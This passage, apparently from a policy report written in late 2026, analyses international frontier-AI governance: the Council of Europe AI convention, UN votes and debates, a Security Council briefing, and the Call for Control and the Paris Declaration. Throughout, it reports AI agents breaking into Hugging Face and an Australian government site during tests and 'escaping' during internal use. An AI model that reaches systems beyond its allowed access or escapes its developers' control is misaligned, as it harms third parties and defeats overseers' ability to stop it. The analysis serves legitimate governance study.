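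The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed three such declarations in October 2026, on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's chapters to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures.

The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects on grounds of legal certainty, arguing that an unclear rule is especially risky when companies do so much of the development and deployment. This is a strong point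 because private firms build nearly all the leading models. The declarations do at least make each government's choice public, so other parties and its own citizens can hold it to account.

### Security, defence and research

The convention has three exclusions, which differ in how much they leave out.

- National security: a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. It may still choose to do so. The activities must in any case respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions.
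- National defence: these matters are outside the convention altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Other international law still applies.
- Research and development: the convention does not cover work on systems that developers have not yet made available for use, unless they test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

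The security exclusion depends on an activity's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. The convention still applies to the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. These limits are sensible in principle, but the government that wants to use the exclusion is also the first to judge whether it applies. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they left serious doubts about legal certainty and enforcement.

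The research exclusion has received less attention, but it matters more for the most capable models. It is based on the assumption that a system does little harm before release, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a counterexample. The exception for risky testing might cover such a case. The parties must also exchange information, as appropriate, on risks that arise in research.

### A frontier model in a party state

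If the convention is in force, its research exclusion applies while a private firm in a party state trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The convention does not require a licence, a limit on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) or notice to the government that training has begun.

Tests inside a sealed computer system would also normally fall outside the convention. A test in which agents could reach other organisations' computers might be covered, because the agents might get at personal data and so interfere with privacy. The tests that led to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face arguably had that potential. If the United States had been a party, it could have been obliged to have measures against such risks, but OpenAI would have had no duty under the convention itself. The convention also sets no deadline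 for warning another country, so Australia would not have learned any earlier of the intrusion into its Medicare statistics site.

Once the firm releases the model to the public, its obligations depend on the party's declaration. A state that has chosen as Norway did must extend its measures on risk assessment, documentation and, where appropriate, pre-release testing to private developers. A state that has chosen as Ukraine did must address the same risks but could rely partly on promises from the firm. The convention would add little for a firm in the EU, because the AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

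If a public welfare agency uses the model to help decide who receives benefits, the full set of duties applies whichever declaration the state has made, because the agency is a public authority. If the model substantially informs a decision that significantly affects a claimant's rights, the claimant must have enough information to challenge the decision and somewhere to complain. The convention handles this kind of case best. If the intelligence service uses the same model to protect national security, the government need not apply the convention, and if the army uses it for defence, the convention does not apply.

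The convention never requires a state to make sure that it can shut a model down, or to stop a firm from building a more powerful one. It does not mention loss of control. The explanatory report comes closest, in a passage on human oversight of decisions that affect people's rights. It says that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. The report is not binding, though a future protocol could turn this advice into a rule. The convention covers the rights-related risks that states now debate and only touches on the others.

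### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU has signed as a body. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, so six of the eleven non-member states that joined the negotiations have not signed.

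Only two signatories, the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina, have ratified the convention. The EU signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, during a ministerial session in Chișinău. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first Council of Europe member state to ratify on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, October 2026). The November edition lists no further steps on the convention as of the 26th.

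The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. So three more signatories must ratify, including at least two member states. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the next month. If all three ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

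Five ratifications is a low threshold compared with the 35 that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties needed, so a high threshold does not explain the slow progress. One reason may be that the EU joined without any of its 27 members signing separately, although all of them belong to the Council of Europe. Unless that changes, the member states still needed must come from the 14 others that have signed but not yet ratified.

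The United States also signed the convention on the first day, in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency, but has not ratified it. A treaty normally needs the approval of two thirds of the US Senate. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so American ratification is unlikely during his term. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Uruguay signed that September, but no country outside Europe has ratified the convention.

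States that took no part in the negotiations, such as China and India, cannot join until the convention is in force. The Committee of Ministers may then invite them only if every existing party agrees, although the preamble refers to a "globally applicable" legal framework.

### Whether the wider membership was worth it

Critics think the negotiators gave up too much to make the convention acceptable outside Europe. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, examined the available negotiating documents in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and found that the text had lost some of its concrete protection during the negotiations, including in its approach to risk. She links the convention's treatment of public and private users of AI to the setting in which states negotiated. According to news reports during the talks, the United States wanted each government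 to decide how to treat companies, while the European Commission wanted the convention to cover them.

A small change to the preamble is one example of how the text was softened. Competing versions in the draft of December 2023 referred to a "right to the protection of personal data". The final preamble refers to people's privacy rights and to "the protection of personal data", without calling the latter a right. The change was probably made because European law recognises such a right in general terms and American federal law does not. A preamble creates no duties, so the change weakened the convention only slightly, and much less than the option on private companies did.

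The drafters reply that a convention with many parties can become stronger over time. They wrote that they wanted as many countries as possible to join, so they added a clause for federal countries whose central governments cannot impose every duty on their states or provinces. They also expected that governments that had chosen the looser option for companies would develop their approach as regulation evolved. Article 22 lets every party protect people more than the convention requires, so the EU could join without weakening its own law. A stricter convention might have attracted few parties beyond countries that already follow EU rules or intend to.

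Making concessions to attract states from outside Europe was reasonable in 2024, when the United States was willing to sign, but it has not worked so far. None of the five non-European signatories has ratified the convention. The concessions are open to every state, and Ukraine, a European state, has already used the one on companies. The approach could still succeed if Canada or Japan ratifies and then tightens its rules. It would be harder to repeat in a treaty on frontier AI. A state can protect its own citizens' rights even if its neighbours do less, but it has little reason to restrain its AI companies if a rival can meet the same obligation with voluntary promises.

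## The United Nations: the Global Dialogue, the General Assembly votes and the Security Council

The United Nations has 193 member states, whereas the Council of Europe has struggled to bring in countries from outside Europe. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can only make recommendations to them. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but these need the votes of at least nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block one by voting against it. The United States and China can therefore each veto any binding decision on AI.

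| Body | What it can do about AI | What it cannot do | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommend policies, create UN bodies, call a treaty conference | Bind states or companies | Passed two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024; set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025 |
| Second Committee | Send drafts on economic questions to the Assembly | Adopt them on the Assembly's behalf | Approved a Russian draft on AI in November 2026 |
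| Global Dialogue | Bring governments, companies and researchers together to talk | Negotiate a treaty or make rules | Met in Geneva in July 2026 |
| Security Council | Order all states to act against a threat to peace | Act against a permanent member's veto | Debated AI several times, without ordering anything |
| Secretary-General and human rights chief | Warn, report and propose | Bind anyone | António Guterres's call for "responsible pacing"; a letter from Volker Türk |

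### The resolutions of 2024 and the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王, 2026), a reprinted Chinese news report, says the resolution's main principle is that people must come first at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to use. The resolution's firmest clause calls on states and companies to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, but the resolution created no body to check whether they comply.

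China followed on 1 July with a resolution on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, and it also passed without a vote. The American resolution dealt mostly with how AI systems should behave, while the Chinese one dealt with access to them. Each power could support the other's resolution without giving up much, because neither text was binding and both left out military AI.

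The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 went a little further by providing for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It covers digital cooperation in general, from internet access to data, and AI is the subject of one of its five objectives. The Assembly is to hold a high-level review of the Compact at its 82nd session, in 2027.

Governments adopted the Compact as an annex to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment on non-interference in states' domestic affairs, supported by Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and a few others. African states moved that the Assembly should not consider the amendment, and their motion passed by 143 votes to seven. Two years later, Russia presented itself as the defender of the two AI bodies that came out of the Compact.

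### How the Global Dialogue works

Resolution 79/325 of August 2025, which set the terms for the Panel, also set the rules for the Dialogue. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, alongside an existing UN conference. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Ministers have a separate session, and companies, researchers and civil society can take part in the rest. The agenda is limited to non-military AI and includes safe and trustworthy AI, the lack of skills and computing power in poorer countries, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source models.

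At the end, the co-chairs, who are two ambassadors, write a summary. Governments do not negotiate its wording, so it does not commit them to anything, and a government that dislikes a passage can treat it as only the co-chairs' opinion.

The Dialogue gives the 118 countries left out of earlier initiatives a regular meeting where they can question the governments and companies that build AI. It cannot adopt a treaty or open negotiations on one. It also cannot set technical standards, license models, demand information from companies, investigate incidents or order developers to stop.

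The UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during a week of meetings on AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes the meetings as the start of a major effort to assess the technology and consider curbs on its use. In *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, BISI noted at the time that there was already tension between supporters and sceptics of centralised governance, and expected it to grow once the new bodies began to receive funding.

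The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN convened all 193 member states, which had the Panel's first report to work from. Within about six weeks, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), G7 leaders also met the heads of frontier AI companies at Évian in France, and the International Telecommunication Union held its AI for Good summit. Guterres called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" the future, a term for having AI write software from loose instructions.

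The Dialogue's session closed four days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the next one is not until 2027. The Dialogue is therefore better suited to slow-moving subjects, such as skills and compatible rules, than to emergencies.

The 2027 session will be in New York, alongside the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation. Afterwards, the co-chairs are supposed to consult governments and seek common ground on priorities for international AI governance, to inform the review of the Compact. These consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation. A treaty proposal could in principle emerge from them, but the General Assembly would have to decide on it.

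### The divided vote of November 2026

On 24 November the Second Committee, where all member states deal with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Accounts differ on the abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47, and Russian media give 42. The figure of 47 is very probably right. It brings the number of states taking part to 183, exactly as many as voted on a draft about sand and dust storms that the committee also approved. (EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Russian media had published the result before midnight in New York.)

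Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Three of those four had backed Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future. The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military uses of AI. One clause, close to the American resolution of 2024, requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

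The draft's stated purpose was to let governments review the two bodies' first year and confirm their support. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), an article by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, lists the draft's main provisions. They affirm the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI and stress technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the gap between rich and poor countries. The provisions mostly concern access to AI and have little bearing on the dangers of the most capable models.

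The objections were of several kinds:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks on it had begun. It probably meant the review of the Compact in 2027.
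- Britain took the vote itself as proof that the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the New York session. This practical objection is perhaps the most serious one, because a seat in the Dialogue is of little use to a government that cannot afford to send an expert.

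Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that his delegation had removed the most contentious passages during the talks. РАПСИ reports that critics had argued that the draft opened a parallel negotiation, quoted selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary and gave too much attention to open-source technology. The last complaint may explain the American remark about favoured technologies. The summary binds nobody, but it was in dispute within five months because governments had no agreed text to quote instead.

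Chumakov denied that Moscow had wanted to break the consensus on AI. He said that the opponents did not want the text to give priority to developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states holding the technology. Коммерсантъ also quotes him accusing Western governments of using tricks to put off important decisions. His account fits poorly with the objections the opponents stated in the committee, which concerned procedure and neutrality between technologies. But governments do not always give their real reasons, and the country with the largest AI companies has an obvious interest in keeping the word "concentration" out of UN texts.

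Of the 57 countries that voted against the Russian draft, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the Panel's members in February. Most of the others support the Panel and the Dialogue but did not want Russia to define them. The vote was still a break from earlier practice, since the general resolutions on AI in 2024 and the one on the Panel and Dialogue in 2025 had all passed without a vote.

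The plenary of the General Assembly makes the final decision. It was due to take up the draft in December and had not voted by early that month. It usually handles the committee's work in one batch. In 2024, according to the United Nations, the committee's rapporteur presented 39 draft resolutions together and said that consensus had been harder to find than in earlier sessions. The Russian draft will probably pass, because the same states sit in both bodies and abstentions do not count towards the majority.

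Its adoption would give the Dialogue no new powers. The vote is more interesting as an indication of how UN members might divide over a treaty. Of the states that voted yes or no, 58% were in favour, which is less than the two-thirds majority that a treaty conference needs by default to adopt a text.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's monthly rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting of ministers on AI. Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026) reported that a French diplomatic source disclosed the plan nine days beforehand, amid growing worry about the most advanced systems. France first had to show that the subject belonged in a body responsible for peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation explains that France's argument that AI spreads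 dual-use expertise would bring the technology within the Council's remit.

The Council had debated AI in a different tone in September 2025. According to the United Nations record, France's delegate hailed "the major technological revolution of our century" and Britain's David Lammy recommended resilience. A year later, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that AI must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism to govern the technology.

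Several incidents contributed to the change. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

Four outside speakers addressed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of their requests, and Stanciuc adds Bengio's call for licences.

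| Speaker | Main requests | What governments would need to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, agreements that promote AI safe by design, and licences for frontier AI | Regulators able to refuse a licence |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities | A place to agree on the standards, and offices that receive and act on warnings |
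| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Narrow agreements that every country can support, a system to evaluate models and verify commitments, common tests, and notice of serious incidents | Access to models and company records across borders |
| Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | More disclosure, such as a duty to share the full record of an agent's actions, and wider use of open-source tools | A law that compels companies to disclose |

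All four wanted other people to hear about incidents sooner. Altman's request for accurate and rapid reporting came on the day the public learned how slowly OpenAI had told Australia about the intrusion into the country's Medicare statistics site. The request may still be sincere, since a company might well prefer one clear rule to repeated scandals. But OpenAI could have told the Australian government sooner without an international standard.

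Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States have already agreed on most of this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, and in 2004 the Security Council, in resolution 1540, ordered every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire them. A new agreement could usefully add a duty on AI developers to test for this kind of misuse and block it. This duty would lead quickly to the harder items on his list, evaluation and verification, because a government would want to know whether foreign developers were doing the same.

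Delangue was less worried about powerful AI than about its unequal distribution, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He pointed out that the model his company had used to defend itself was Chinese, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). He also objected to science-fiction language about AI. His remedy carries risks, because an attacker can download an open model as easily as a defender can and strip out its safeguards, and a complete record of an agent's break-in may contain working instructions for the next one. Sharing such records with a restricted group first would keep much of the benefit.

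Bengio was the harshest of the four towards the companies. He told ambassadors that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them, and he rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. He is right that a company can choose to stop, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the break-in. But a pause is harder to sustain while rivals continue, so Altman also had a case for cooperation when he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

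Council members did not agree on what to do. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) summarises several positions. France wanted common rules and a global mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and guard better against accidents. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

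Russia's representative wanted people to keep control of AI, but with each state setting its own controls. He said that any international dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus. Two months later, Russia put its own draft to a vote, and it passed over the objections of 57 states.

The meeting produced no resolution or joint statement, but France had called it as a briefing, and the Council did at least hear the companies ask for rules in public. Resolution 1540 ordered all states to pass laws against a danger from private actors, and a similar decision could oblige each state to make its AI developers report serious incidents, without the need for ratification. Any permanent member could veto it, however, and the American and Russian statements make even such a modest order unlikely for now.

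### The Secretary-General's appeals

Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI on 22 September, the day before the Council met. The phrase leaves unclear who would set the pace and how. He was more specific on 24 November, at a Security Council debate on conflict and new technology. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) lists four aims: common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, safeguards to match those risks, and eventually a multilateral framework for managing them under independent oversight.

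He also warned about the use of AI in choosing military targets and commanding nuclear weapons, and about falsehoods so widespread that the parties to a conflict cannot agree on what is real. At the same debate, Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, gave the Council a reason to act quickly, saying that the median time between the discovery of a security flaw and a working attack on it is now less than 24 hours.

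Guterres wanted governments to use the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue to reach these aims. On the same day, the Second Committee split over a text that merely expressed support for the two bodies. Neither body can adopt a common baseline or check that anyone observes it, so the General Assembly would have to give them a wider mandate or create a new body to achieve his aims.

Guterres said that AI companies themselves must be accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. The UN has authority over private companies only through the states where they operate. Aviation and nuclear energy have treaties and international agencies behind their safety rules, while national regulators handle most medicine approvals. For AI, governments would have to choose between these models or combine them. Guterres will not be in office to press governments to do so, since his term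 ends on 31 December 2026.

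## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration

Groups of governments issued two political declarations on the most capable AI models in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Governments that agree about AI can sign a declaration of this kind and invite others to join without waiting for the United Nations. There is no vote, so a government that dislikes the text cannot block it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Companies can also sign, which they cannot do with a treaty, but the promises are not legally binding.

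### The summits since 2023

Both texts follow a series of summits whose declarations were also non-binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to work together on the risks of AI. Dawn reported that the United States and China were among them. Quartz lists two practical results, a deal to vet companies' models before release and an international expert panel. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement without China, and 16 companies made their own safety commitments. France called its February 2025 summit an "action" summit, which CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes as a move away from safety and towards the adoption of AI. China signed the summit's declaration, as did 57 other countries according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), but the United States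 and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit about "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reported. Britain complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a broad declaration that contained only voluntary measures. G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian that June.

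The summits also led to a network of government testing bodies, which the Paris Declaration mentions by name. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network cannot demand access to a model. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute, and the American one had become a centre for "standards and innovation". The network's new name fairly describes its technical work and is probably easier to accept for a government that dislikes talk of AI safety.

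### Who signed the Call

Twenty-two people signed the Call at its launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre gives a figure of 22 countries, but that is the number of signatures. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. About half of the countries are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so the group is more varied than the G7.

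The call does not include the governments with the most control over frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions France's absence.

The sponsors left the Call open to other leaders. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the day after the launch, so one more may have joined overnight. In November, the Paris Declaration gave the Call looser support by listing it among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed the declaration but were not among the Call's first signatories.

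The sponsors explained their reasons in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish statement from the President of the Republic of Finland. President Alexander Stubb said that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The Call itself mentions pace only in reporting a warning from scientists and executives that development could outrun people's ability to manage the risks.

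### What the Call asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes one request to companies, one to governments and regional organisations, and one to the members of the UN.

Companies are to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. Addressing this to companies is odd, because only a government can make a test mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to pass such a law. A requirement to test before release also would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. Outside evaluators might have helped if they had examined the test environment as well as the models.

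The Call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Australia's prime minister signed it two days before he disclosed the intrusion into the Medicare statistics site. The Call does not define a serious incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports. But incident reporting is the request that the signatories could most easily carry out by themselves. They could require prompt reports from any company that sells AI in their markets, wherever it is based. The signatories also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which matters to countries with no testing institute.

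The Call makes its most ambitious request in its weakest terms. It asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a response, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Call proposes no thresholds, and the only response it mentions is bringing states together.

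In the Finnish statement, Stubb went further than the Call he had signed, encouraging UN members to act so that the world would have bodies with these powers. The Call asks them only to explore the idea, which a government could do by commissioning a paper. The softer wording probably made it easier for 20 countries to sign within ten weeks of Hugging Face's first report of the break-in. It also left open whether the institution would resemble a scientific panel, a standards body or an inspectorate.

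Such an institution would need to know when a model had crossed a threshold. If developers ran all the tests, it would learn this only when they chose to announce it. It would therefore need the independent evaluation that the Call asks companies to accept, and some way to check the results across borders.

### How the Paris Declaration came about

President Emmanuel Macron held the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined the discussions by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French government called the document the Paris Call. Others called it the Paris Declaration, which is less easily confused with the Norwegian and Finnish text.

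The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four supporters from civil society, among them Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The next day the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), listed nine of each:

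- Governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were new. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had gone from the list without a public explanation on the page.

The wording also changed in one place. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The word appears nowhere else in the declaration, and none of the commitments specifies who would verify what.

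### What the signatories promised

The declaration mixes promises with statements of opinion, often in the same paragraph. The table separates them.

| Subject | What signatories commit or agree to do | What they only recognise, acknowledge or consider exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The part that the international network of testing bodies can play |
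| Safety standards | Comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Independent testing | Developers support outside evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Nothing further |
| Shutdown | Developers install mechanisms to shut down models within their control | The danger that people remove the safeguards of open models |
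| Company governance | Developers work on a clear structure with independent oversight | The importance of real-time monitoring, internal attack tests and protected reporting lines |
| Incidents | Share information and build reporting and early warning systems | The value of common categories and timely reports, and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | Nothing further |

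The evaluation framework is to cover loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A shared format would let governments compare results from different laboratories, and a public repository would help countries that cannot test models themselves. But the declaration sets no date for either and provides no staff or money. It also does not say who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish, so a developer could keep releasing only the results it likes.

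The promise to comply with safety standards applies only where national authorities have set or recognised some. The clause on outside evaluation is even looser. Besides the condition in the table, it calls only for what is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already invites a few testers could argue that it need not change anything.

The shutdown promise is the firmest one the developers made. It is not qualified by "where appropriate", and it applies during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. However, a developer does not control copies of an open model that others have downloaded. A shutdown mechanism also helps only if somebody decides to use it, and the declaration does not specify what should lead to a shutdown. In July, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but did not realise what they were doing.

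The Paris declaration set weaker expectations for companies on risk limits than the Seoul commitments had. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. This limit was weak because each company chose its own thresholds. The Paris declaration praises the Seoul commitments but does not repeat that promise, and Stanciuc points out that it has no shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth.

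The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential", but they only see value in sharing timely information and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not agree on a deadline. OpenAI's twelve-week delay in telling Australia would be embarrassing under the text but would not clearly violate it.

The governments' promise to whistleblowers is more definite. They are to provide channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. These channels could be important because OpenAI employees had described pressure to keep quiet about an earlier incident. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, which did not sign. Canada or Britain can hear concerns from employees there but can do little if the companies dismiss them.

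### Who stayed out

Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign. Google and Meta had both joined the Seoul commitments two years earlier, so they do not object to voluntary commitments in principle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not. The Chinese government did not sign either. Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but this was an overstatement, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting and left without signing.

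Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call appear on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Australia, Germany, Singapore, Spain and the European Commission backed the Call but are not on the list. They may have had practical reasons, since the organisers kept the declaration open for more signatures. Together, the two texts have signatures from 24 countries, but neither the United States nor China has signed either.

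### What has followed

Norway has made the clearest plans. On 6 November, three days before the Paris meeting, its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the ministry intends to follow up the Call. Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia also signed the Call, so most of the region already agrees on its aims. The region could be a good place to try out a common incident report, although none of these countries is home to a leading frontier developer.

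Norway and Britain then signed a statement of intent on 12 November. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and its counterpart AI Norway are to share their methods and their knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing infrastructure and military AI. The ministers committed to "explore collaboration" in these areas, and the statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway would gain from Britain's testing experience, but the two governments cooperating here already agreed.

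Britain plans to go further during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain would take international AI standards to the G20. The United States, China and India are all members, so Britain could present the ideas from Paris to governments that have signed neither declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, and any of them could weaken the text.

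### Whether declarations are a good place to start

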